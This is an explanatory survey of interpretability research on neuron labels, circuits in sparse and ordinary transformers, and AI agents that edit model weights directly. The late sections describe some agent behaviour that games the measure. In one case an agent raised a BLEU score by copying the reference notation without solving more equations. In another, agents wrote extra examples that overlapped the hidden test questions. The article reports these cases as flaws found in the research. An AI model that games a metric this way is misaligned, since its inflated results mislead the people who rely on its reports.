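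This uses information that ordinary labels can miss, because a neuron's activation may depend on words far back in the text. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama, the eight preceding tokens could explain activations well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the similarity of their inputs, s₁, and of their effects on the output, s₂. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

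similarity = 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

If s₁ is 0.9 and s₂ is 0.6, the result is 0.72. If s₂ is −0.5, the result is 0, so neurons that respond to the same words but promote opposite answers tend to end up in different groups. When the system sorted the neurons for the capitals task into 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23 per cent of pairs under three standard clustering methods. The groups were still not very distinct, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 (1 means perfectly separated groups and about 0 means overlapping ones).

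Arora and colleagues compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had already chosen for the Dallas question. They scored both by simulation, as in earlier work. For inputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 and the human ones 0.78. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. But ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts for each group. It also scored the descriptions on the same prompts it had used to write them, so the scores don't measure how well the descriptions fit what the neurons do in other text.

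Ablation is a better test of whether the groups matter. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas question. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 per cent. None of the other 23 groups tested on this question lowered "Austin" below 87 per cent. Most groups in a traced circuit have little effect alone, which makes the strong effects of these two more convincing.

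Results for two further questions, about cities in California and Georgia, show that the same change can have different effects within one task. The table gives the probability of the correct capital in per cent. The first row is a rough baseline, because Warwick is in Rhode Island, which none of the questions are about.

| Group set to zero | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not[Warwick geography]" | 96.9 | 94.5 | 33.6 |
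| "capital city first token" | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| "state name bias" | 94.1 | 74.2 | 43.6 |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4 | not reported | 26.6 |

On the third question, the model usually ranked "Georgia" above the correct "Atlanta". Ablating "state name bias" corrected this, as expected from the label, but also lowered the probability of "Sacramento" by about 20 points. Making the change permanent to fix the answer about Georgia would have made the answer about California less reliable.

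The label "not[southern capitals]" means that the group suppresses the names of southern capitals, so removing the group should make those names more likely. Removing it made Austin more likely but Atlanta less likely. Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate, which may be true for the Dallas question, but an editor relying on this one would have predicted the wrong effect on Atlanta.

They also used ADAG to study why Llama sometimes gives unsafe medical advice. Steering single groups at all token positions, which is closer to a weight edit, strongly affected how often this happened. In several cases it also made more of the model's answers incoherent, which an editor would have to check for.

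*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler method, in which a language model reads the labels of the units in a circuit and sorts them into groups. On questions about state capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. This shows that the labels contain enough information to recognise the step, but not that the units in the group cause the answer. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, similarly criticise labels for learned features because researchers often base them on a feature's activations on large bodies of text without testing the feature's effects.

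### Why a small circuit can consist of neurons with many meanings

A small circuit is compatible with the evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, because a circuit only describes what neurons do on one task. If a neuron responds to plural nouns, chemical terms and Portuguese verbs, probably only its response to plural nouns matters in a set of English sentences used to study subjects and verbs, so the neuron can look perfectly specialised on those sentences.

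Arora and colleagues ablated neurons by setting them to their average activations, which also helps to keep the circuits small. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every test sentence, ablating it this way changes nothing, even if the model depends on it. Deleting the neuron's output vector would remove that contribution. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the researchers set ablated activations to zero, so the choice of ablation does not explain neurons' advantage over the other units.

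A rough count suggests that circuits have to share neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. If every task needed 200 that no other task used, the model could do only about 2,300 tasks, and it can surely do more.

Neuron 936 in layer 30 is an example of such sharing. In the addition experiment, it counted against the model's top answers, about three times as strongly when the sum ended in 1. In another experiment, where the model had to give the opposites of words in nine languages, it contributed to the answers when the question was in English and counted against them when it was in Russian. Its two automatic labels mention numerical patterns and phrases starting with "here are", but neither addition nor opposites. Scaling the neuron's output vector to improve the model's addition would also change its effect on questions about opposites, and an editor relying on the labels would have no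 reason to test for that.

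## Language models trained with few connections per neuron

Ordinary training doesn't stop a neuron from taking part in many unrelated tasks, as the Llama circuits show. To discourage this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights have to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). If labels fit these models' neurons better, some of the imprecision in the earlier cases comes from how developers train models rather than from how researchers label neurons.

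### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the running state. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has two rows of reading weights and one of writing weights, each with 4,096 entries, for a total of 12,288 connections. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

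This gives the coordinates of the running state a special status they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the space would turn most of the zero weights into other numbers, which the training rule doesn't allow. Each neuron also has only a few connections through which to read a concept, so the model works best when the concept is stored in one or a few coordinates.

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 coordinates, and they were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. They had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. The largest had 1.9 billion weights, counting the zeros.

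Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For example, it has to end a list with one square bracket or two, or decide from a file's name whether to open it for reading or writing. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. A loss of 0.15 means a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

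The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python equally well. Part of this gap comes from measuring circuit size in connections. If ten coordinates feed ten neurons in an ordinary model, the circuit has 100 connections, because none of the weights is zero. Twenty such units in a sparse model might have only 15 connections. In a later replication that measured size in units instead, circuits were still smaller in sparse models on two of the three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker.

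### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Python accepts both single and double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections:

| Unit | What it responds to or does |
|---|---|
| Neuron 863, first MLP block | Responds to double quotation marks |
| Neuron 2790, first MLP block | Responds to single quotation marks |
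| Coordinate 985 | Positive after an opening mark of either kind |
| Coordinate 460 | Positive after a double mark, negative after a single one |
| Attention head 82, layer 10 | Finds the opening mark and copies its type |
| Coordinate 83 | Receives the type and determines the closing mark |

The two neurons together write to coordinates 985 and 460. The attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. It multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key, and copies most from the tokens where the product is largest. The key comes from coordinate 985 and the copied value from coordinate 460.

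If the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, the opening mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95 per cent, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.95 or −0.95 to coordinate 83, and the model closes the string with the same kind of mark.

Gao and colleagues checked this account by ablation. When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, the model still did the task almost perfectly. Across the tasks, ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model had no complete substitute elsewhere. They also tested the claim that the query is effectively a constant. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query.

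The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone editing the weights to change how the model closes strings would therefore have 32 other connections to check, instead of many thousands. Some labels are also accurate outside the task. On ordinary code, coordinate 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose it as an unusually clean example, and other units in the circuit do not have a single meaning on all text.

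A second circuit allowed a harder test. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 tokens give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. If the model works this way, it should close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the complete model did. Gao and colleagues found that similarly capable ordinary models make the same mistake. Those models may use the same method, or long lists may be difficult for small models.

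### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip, which handles scattered weights better.

At a fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect to train frontier models this way,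 but hope to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

Making an existing model sparse would take less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, but it may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image model did not shrink the share of the remaining weights that its circuits took up. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse. The most important attention heads in the new model overlapped only partly with those in the original, though more than chance would predict. A circuit found in the sparse version could therefore mislead someone who wanted to edit the original.

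### Bridges to an ordinary model

To study an existing model without changing it, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge is a pair of small learned functions that translate the ordinary model's running state into the sparse model's and back.

The training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also includes mixed runs, in which one model processes the first layers, a bridge translates the state, and the other model processes the rest. The resulting prediction should match the ordinary model's. Without this requirement, the sparse model could learn to give the same answers through quite different steps.

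Gao and colleagues then used the bridges to carry a change from the sparse model to the ordinary one. Let z be the activation of a chosen coordinate in the sparse model on the actual prompt, z′ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and b the direction in the ordinary model that the bridge assigns to this coordinate. At each token, they added

s · (z′ − z) · b

to the ordinary model's state, with a strength s between 0 and 1.

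In the first experiment, the prompt contained a double-quoted string and the contrasting prompt a single-quoted one. When Gao and colleagues changed a coordinate that tracks the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second experiment, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the contrasting prompt ended in "while True", which needs a colon. The colon became more probable, though the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe the results as consistent with "at least partially successful editing".

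Both experiments steer the model without editing its weights. The change also depends on z′, so the experimenter has to know how the sparse model would respond to the contrasting prompt. Two coordinates in a four-layer model are a small sample, and the experiments measure success on the target prompts but not locality. An editor could try to make the change permanent by removing the direction b from the ordinary model's output vectors, as with the difference-in-means direction earlier, but this would also affect the model's output on other texts.

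### Circuits that are readable but wrong

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The circuits were again small and looked interpretable, but four findings suggest that they can misrepresent the model.

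One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no well-trained model would do. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about ten units, so the search does find smaller circuits for real behaviour, but it can also assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model doesn't have.

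The circuit for the real pronoun task omits a step found in the original model, where an attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the circuit, that head attends equally to every token, but the circuit still works because its remaining units respond only to names.

Some units also responded to different text in the pruned and original models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Someone who labelled such a unit from the pruned model and then edited it in the original would affect the wrong texts.

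A circuit that works on the sentences used to find it can still fail on new ones. In a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gives the right pronoun. The original model was right on 81 per cent of sentences with two names of the same gender, where that method fails, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

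Part of the explanation is that the model divides its running state by the state's overall size before choosing a token. Suppose many units together push the state by 5 towards the right answer, and the state's size is 50, so the push after division is 0.1. If pruning leaves one unit with a push of 1 and shrinks the state to size 2, the result is 0.5, so a minor unit can appear to produce the answer alone. Holding the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger but improved performance on the same-gender sentences in only one of the two models tested.

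The criticism applies to the search for circuits, and the replication does not settle whether sparse training itself is useful. Its circuits may also be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, because it set the removed units to zero instead of their averages. Using averages may have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 units for the pronoun task. One reader of the replication suggested ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of units, so that the search could not rely on the effects of removed units cancelling out.

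Gao and colleagues had already written that setting the supposedly irrelevant units to their average values is an imperfect test. A stricter test gives those units values from other texts, and it was much harder for their early circuits to pass. Their best evidence against the criticism is that they predicted from a circuit that the model would fail on long lists, then observed this failure in the complete model.

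Comparisons between circuits can also be unreliable. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained ordinary and sparse models to choose steps in logical proofs. The models' circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties in the heads' scores at random.

### Labels for single weights

With so few connections left, researchers can try to label each weight instead of each neuron. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for recognising those places, such as "the token is import or from".

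To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, but keeping it active where the rule applies limits the rise to 1 unit, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight active only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost none of the effect. A rule had to score at least 75 per cent on the first test and at most 25 per cent on the second, and could cover no more than half of all tokens.

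Setting a weight to zero is a weight edit, so these labels, unlike labels based on activations, predict where an edit will matter. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose rule succeeded on the text used to write it, and the percentage whose rule succeeded reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 15.0 |
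| Sparse, stories (the replication) | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, stories (the replication) | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. But single weights in ordinary models usually have very small effects, so the low rates in those models may partly mean that one weight is too small a unit to label. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, which probably excluded some weights with a clear but more abstract role.

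A correct neuron label can still be too coarse, as neuron 863 shows. It has four nonzero input weights, and their rules describe different places where double quotes occur, including assignments, dictionary entries and the comments that document a function. Three of the four rules passed the test, though the weight for one of those three had too little effect to measure reliably. An editor might therefore be able to change the neuron's response in one of these contexts without deleting its output vector.

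### Whether the labeller or the training is at fault

The most direct evidence comes from models with sparse activations rather than sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active on each token. They trained five-layer models on children's stories. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 neurons in each model from the texts that activated them most, then used each label to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

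| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| At most eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The first and last models predict text equally well. Since the labeller was the same, the difference of 0.26 must come from the neurons. More neurons helped only a little, and most of the gain came from limiting how many could be active.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of what a typical neuron in the new layer responded to. One of the new neurons combined four unrelated roles, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". This shows that compressing many simple neurons into fewer can produce polysemantic ones, though it doesn't prove that ordinary training produces them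 this way.

So imprecise labels result at least partly from how developers train models, and a better labeller could not give every ordinary neuron a short, accurate label. The labeller still matters, since Choi and colleagues found good labels for some Llama neurons only after many attempts. The test may also favour sparse neurons, because it compares texts that activate a neuron with texts that don't, and barely measures weak activations. Limiting activity also has a drawback, though a smaller one than making weights sparse. The model with limited activity needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss.

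## AI agents that find and edit weights directly

Training models to be easier to read does not help with models that already exist. Someone has to search through their hundreds of thousands of neurons, and researchers have begun to give that search to AI agents, which are language models that can run code, look at the results and decide what to try next. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported that one such agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had repaired a small language model by editing its weights without any training.

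Several studies followed within weeks. They are preprints, many of their results come from one to three runs, and they mostly edited models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Their figures may not hold up, but some studies include controls that show what an edit really did.

### A model that kept going in circles

Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that often repeated itself while reasoning without reaching an answer. According to Koltcov and colleagues' summary, Astra studied the weights, found the cause of the repetition, and changed the output vectors of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. Each vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.016 per cent of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

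Astra had searched for the edit on problems outside the test, so it could not simply have written the test answers into the weights. But the edit may not have made the model better at mathematics. Critics cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) attribute the gain to stopping the loops. They found that the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings (the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities). Goworek and colleagues reproduced the blog post's results on small game-playing networks but did not rerun the Qwen edit.

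None of the follow-up papers explains how Astra chose the 128 neurons or whether it labelled them. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the same model and published the steps of its search in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, which is the best evidence on how an agent chooses neurons.

### How one search arrived at a single neuron

Astra could analyse Qwen's weights in Python up to 300 times, but could make only 50 requests to run the model, each containing up to several hundred prompts. Some requests had Qwen answer practice questions, and others returned its activations on a text that Astra supplied. Astra was not allowed to use gradients or train the model.

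On the first 128 practice questions, the model gave 19 correct answers and hit the length limit 111 times. Astra then tried several repairs on a set of 48 questions, of which the original model got six right. Removing an attention head in layer 15 raised the score to eight, deleting 24 neurons sensitive to repetition raised it to ten, and deleting ten neurons that promoted words of reconsideration raised it to nine. The last repair was the closest to an edit guided by labels, because Astra chose the neurons by the words they promoted, but it made little difference.

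Astra had more success when it constructed a direction itself. It averaged Qwen's stored vectors for "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", and subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument forward, including "Therefore", "So" and "Next". After some rescaling, this gave a direction q of length 1, which Astra subtracted from the output vector of neuron 507 in layer 23:

d₅₀₇′ = d₅₀₇ − q

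The block's output therefore changes by −a₅₀₇(x)·q. Layer 23 is the model's last, because the numbering starts at 0, so no later layer can change what the neuron adds. When the neuron's activation is positive, the edit makes words of doubt less likely and words of progress more likely. After rounding, the edit changed 1,023 weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent.

Astra also ran controls on the 48 questions:

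| Change to the output vector of neuron 507 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 20 |
| Delete the vector | 4 |
| Add half the doubt direction | 0 |
| Use a random direction of the same length | 10 |

Deleting the vector did not help, so the neuron's original contribution did not cause the loops. Astra used the neuron as a switch for a new contribution. Someone who searched the neuron's old output for signs of doubt would have had no reason to choose it. The edit's success does not justify calling it "the looping neuron".

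The random direction did worse than the chosen one but still gave four more correct answers than the original model. On 48 questions, that gain could be chance, or it could mean that almost any disturbance breaks some loops. Hu and colleagues report results for only one random direction and none for the doubt direction on a random neuron. An earlier attempt to redirect neuron 40 in the same layer lowered the score to one, which suggests the choice of neuron matters. But Hu and colleagues don't say what neuron 507 responds to or how often it fires. If it fires on most tokens, the edit is close to a general penalty on words like "Wait".

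Such a penalty could also suppress useful doubts. Astra compared repeated doubts with useful reasoning in fixed texts, and according to the search record, the edit was imperfectly selective. On 1,152 further practice questions, it still corrected 377 answers and spoiled only 19. On 64 problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, the model got none right with or without the edit. This fits the view that the edit lets the model finish problems it could already solve.

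### Three repairs of the same fault

Astra searched for a repair two more times, starting from the original model each time. All three searches ended in the second MLP matrix of layer 23, but with very different edits:

| Search | Form of the edit | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One output vector | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second | Whole matrix | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
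| Third | Whole matrix | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The second and third edits have the same general form as ROME's, with one fixed direction scaled by a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Astra chose the weights in that sum by comparing activations late in a loop with activations near the loop's start. Both edits also push the model away from "Wait", so the searches found the same word to suppress but different ways to detect when to suppress it.

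Hu and colleagues conclude that an edit's structure matters more than its size. The smallest edit worked best, which supports their claim about size. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of structure, because the edits also differed in strength and each kind of search ran only once. The blog post's edit also repairs the same fault, but in different places, layers 15 and 19. A successful repair therefore doesn't show where the fault was, just as ROME can change a fact at almost any layer.

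The best mathematics edit also helped on other tests. Accuracy on SciBench, a set of university science problems, rose from 1.38 to 21.48 per cent, more than the 18.49 per cent Astra achieved with an edit made for SciBench. Accuracy at following precise instructions rose by 12 points. These gains are side effects by the usual standard of locality, but they are welcome here. They suggest that the loops were harming the model on many kinds of question.

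### Searches that end without an edit

In all, Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches on seven benchmarks and two models. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that its best candidate edit helped. In a search on medical questions, for example, one edit raised correct answers from 21 to 32 out of 64. A different edit was then tested on a much larger sample, where it sharply reduced unfinished answers but lowered correct answers from 1,376 to 1,356 out of 3,072. An agent that tries dozens of edits on small samples will find some that look good by luck, so Astra was probably right to keep the original weights.

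Gains were smaller on the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 97.70 per cent of MATH-500. Astra's best candidate edit for MATH-500 raised the score on practice questions by nearly 30 points but lowered the test score by 0.35 points, and Astra discarded it. The edits it kept gained 1.85 points on instructions, 3.03 on SciBench and 1.54 on scientific programming, where the gain amounts to one more solved problem out of 65.

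The edit for instructions multiplied the output vector of one neuron in layer 16 by −32, so the neuron pushes 32 times as hard in the opposite direction. In a practice test with 1,920 answers, this cut unfinished answers from 58 to 2 and total length by about 30 per cent, while accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.1 per cent. Such a large factor takes the neuron's contribution far outside its normal range, and no one could predict the result from a label based on ordinary text.

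### Higher scores without more correct answers

Koltcov and colleagues point out that the MIT experiment has no comparison with random edits of the same size. They included such controls when they ran their own experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, using an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model than Astra. Unlike Astra, this agent could use gradients to fit its edits on practice data.

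In one task, the agent had to improve the model's score on differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the symbols in an answer match those in a reference answer. Koltcov and colleagues also checked by computer whether each solution satisfied the equation, but didn't give the agent the results.

The table shows the test results for second-order equations. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.456.

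| Version | Weights changed | BLEU gain | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | | 81% |
| Run 1 | 64 output vectors in layers 15 and 19 | 0.145 | 76% |
| Run 2 | Stored vectors of two tokens | 0.133 | 82% |
| Run 3 | 85 output vectors in layer 27 | 0.110 | 83% |

Random edits of the same size changed BLEU by less than 0.01 on the practice questions. In all three runs, the agent found that the references used a particular notation, such as braces around subscripts, and made the model write its answers in the same style. The model did not solve more equations, but a standard test of edit success would have counted this as a clear improvement.

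A stronger edit widened the gap between the BLEU score and correctness. Multiplying the changes from run 1 by 1.5 gave a BLEU score of 0.542 on practice questions, still above the original 0.461, but the share of correct solutions fell from 88 to 40 per cent.

Koltcov and colleagues conclude from the random edits that the effect depends on the direction the agent found and not on the choice of neurons. Their controls support only the claim about direction. They tried random directions on random neurons and on the agent's neurons, but did not try the agent's direction on other neurons. Run 3 suggests that the choice of neurons can matter. In that run, the agent trained a detector on the activations of 85 neurons to recognise when the model was about to choose between two notations. The detector gave false alarms in only 0.3 per cent of cases. The agent then wrote one direction into all 85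 output vectors, scaled by each neuron's weight in the detector. The neurons were useful together because of when they fired, regardless of how any one of them might have been labelled.

### A real gain on emotion classification

The improvement on a second task was real. The model had to label each Reddit comment with one of six emotions or "neutral". It originally gave one of these seven answers only 39 per cent of the time, and its most frequent answer on the practice comments was "sympathetic", which was not a permitted label. Its original test accuracy was 8.4 per cent, below the 14 per cent expected from guessing.

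The agent's edits raised accuracy to between 39 and 45 per cent in the three runs, and raised the average F1 score over the seven classes from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. An edit that only forced the model to give a permitted answer left F1 at 0.101, and one with random directions left it at 0.103. So most of the gain must come from the model recognising the right emotion.

In two runs, the agent trained a simple classifier to read the emotion from the model's final running state, then wrote that classifier into the stored vectors for the seven answers. In the other run, it used 384 neurons in the last layer. The original model seems to have already represented the emotions but not used them in its answers.

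Koltcov and colleagues then trained a classifier with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and wrote it into the vectors the agent had chosen in the first run. Its F1 was 0.424, within the range of the agent's own results. The agent may therefore have contributed mainly by finding where to put a classifier. No one has tested whether an ordinary search program could have found the same place.

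### Two sets of neurons the model can do without

Koltcov and colleagues also asked the agent to delete as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering BLEU on any type of equation by more than 0.01. They call the resulting list of deleted neurons a mask. Two of the three masks met this limit on both sets of test questions:

| Mask | Neurons deleted | Where most of them were | Correct solutions on the two test sets |
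|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 81%, 84% |
| Run 2 | 37,632 (15%) | Last layers | 76%, 79% |
| Run 3 | 31,360 (12.5%) | First layers | 79%, 90% |

The two masks share only 86 neurons. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 4,700 (12.5 per cent of 37,632), so the agent found two almost entirely separate groups that the model can do without.

The groups may still matter, because each may make up for the loss of the other. Koltcov and colleagues did not test this by deleting both groups together. Still, their result shows that a single deletion test can't establish which neurons are responsible for a behaviour, because the outcome depends on what remains. A neuron may play a part in the behaviour even if the model still works without it.

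A comparison between tasks also shows that a neuron's usefulness for an edit is different from its importance to the original model, and a label records neither. The run 2 mask deletes 31 of the 85 neurons that the agent had used for one of the notation edits. Those 31 were a good place to write a new behaviour, but the original model hardly depended on them. The 64 neurons used for another notation edit were among the most important in their layers by a standard measure, and none of the three masks deletes any of them.

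### Neurons rewritten to recognise a prompt

Agents can also overwrite a neuron to give it a new role. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave 16 examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into French, to four leading models, including Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These agents had to edit a model so that it did the task without being given any examples.

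Language models can usually do such tasks if the prompt contains a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Earlier work had found that the examples shift the model's running state in much the same direction whatever the question. Adding this direction, called the task vector, can replace the examples. The agents often measured it and wrote it into neurons that had been nearly silent. Let k be a direction that detects the end of a prompt in the test's "Input: … Output:" format, v the task vector, and α a scale. An agent gave neuron j the weights

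gⱼ = uⱼ = αk

dⱼ = v / (α · SiLU(α))

where gⱼ and uⱼ are its two reading rows. If z = k·x measures how well the current state matches the format, the neuron then adds

z · SiLU(αz) / SiLU(α) · v

to the running state. For z = 1 this is exactly v. For z = 0.1 it is at most 1 per cent of v, because the neuron multiplies two weak signals together. Ordinary text therefore hardly triggers it.

Such a neuron reads the prompt's format and writes the task, which makes it harder to label than expected, given that its designer chose both. In 23 runs with neurons of this kind, the median activation of the strongest neurons was 6.1 on prompts for their own task, 4.0 on prompts for one of the other tasks, and zero on ordinary text. A label such as "translation into French" would be imprecise, because the neuron would not activate on a translation request worded differently.

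In tests on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Fable's finished edits changed a median of only 8,512 weights and reached an average accuracy of 88.5 per cent, about the same as putting 16 examples in the prompt. When the prompt was reworded as a question and answer, the edits' accuracy fell to 13 per cent. Accuracy with examples in the prompt stayed at 89 per cent, and a small edit trained with gradients kept 48 per cent. By the standards of fact editing, Fable's edits had high edit success but very poor generality.

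The problem came partly from the instructions, which specified the test format. When Skianis and Likas told Astra that the score would cover four wordings, average accuracy on them rose from 32 to 78 per cent, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 per cent and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights. On five wordings that Astra had not seen, accuracy was still only 21 per cent. Astra seems to have covered more formats without finding a general way to recognise the task.

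Small edits usually did little harm to the model's handling of ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5 per cent, compared with 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million. Perplexity did not capture every side effect, though. Edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered the model's accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average, and two of the edits that lowered it changed only 4,478 weights each. Small edits can have this effect because a neuron that responds to a format shared by several tasks will also fire on tasks the edit was not meant to change.

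The accuracy figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the agents already knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. In some runs, the examples they wrote covered up to 98 per cent of the hidden test questions. When Fable could use only the 16 examples it was given, its edits reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on one set of examples, while gradient-based methods reached 85.5 to 87.5 per cent.

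### How far the agents' explanations hold up

An agent can explain its edits, and an editor might treat those explanations as labels. Several explanations from Koltcov and colleagues' agent were right. In all three runs, the agent found that BLEU rewarded notation, and Koltcov and colleagues confirmed this. The agent also identified some of its pruning results as too close to the limit to be reliable.

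Its explanations of pruning were less consistent. In one run, it calculated that deleting a neuron in the first seven layers did 14 times as much damage as deleting one in the late layers, so it left the early layers alone. In another, it deleted 58 per cent of the neurons in the first six layers, and the model still solved 86 per cent of the practice equations, down from 88 per cent. In the third, it concluded that pruning the middle layers did the most damage. Each conclusion may hold for the way the agent ranked neurons in that run, but none reliably shows which layers the model needs.

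Readable neurons, meaning those with a recognisable role, do not always produce an edit's effect. Skianis and Likas took 47 edits that contained readable neurons and applied only the changes to those neurons. This kept at least 90 per cent of the edit's accuracy in 37 cases, but in 28 of them the edit changed only readable neurons. In five cases, other changes produced the result, and an editor who read the weights and the agent's explanation would probably have credited the wrong changes.

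The most accurate descriptions are of networks that an agent wrote from scratch. Goworek and colleagues studied Astra's network for the computer game Breakout, in which 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two agents independently translated the network into Python programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The agents also agreed on what the network's neurons do, such as tracking the ball's direction and predicting where it will land, and their account matched Astra's description of the design.

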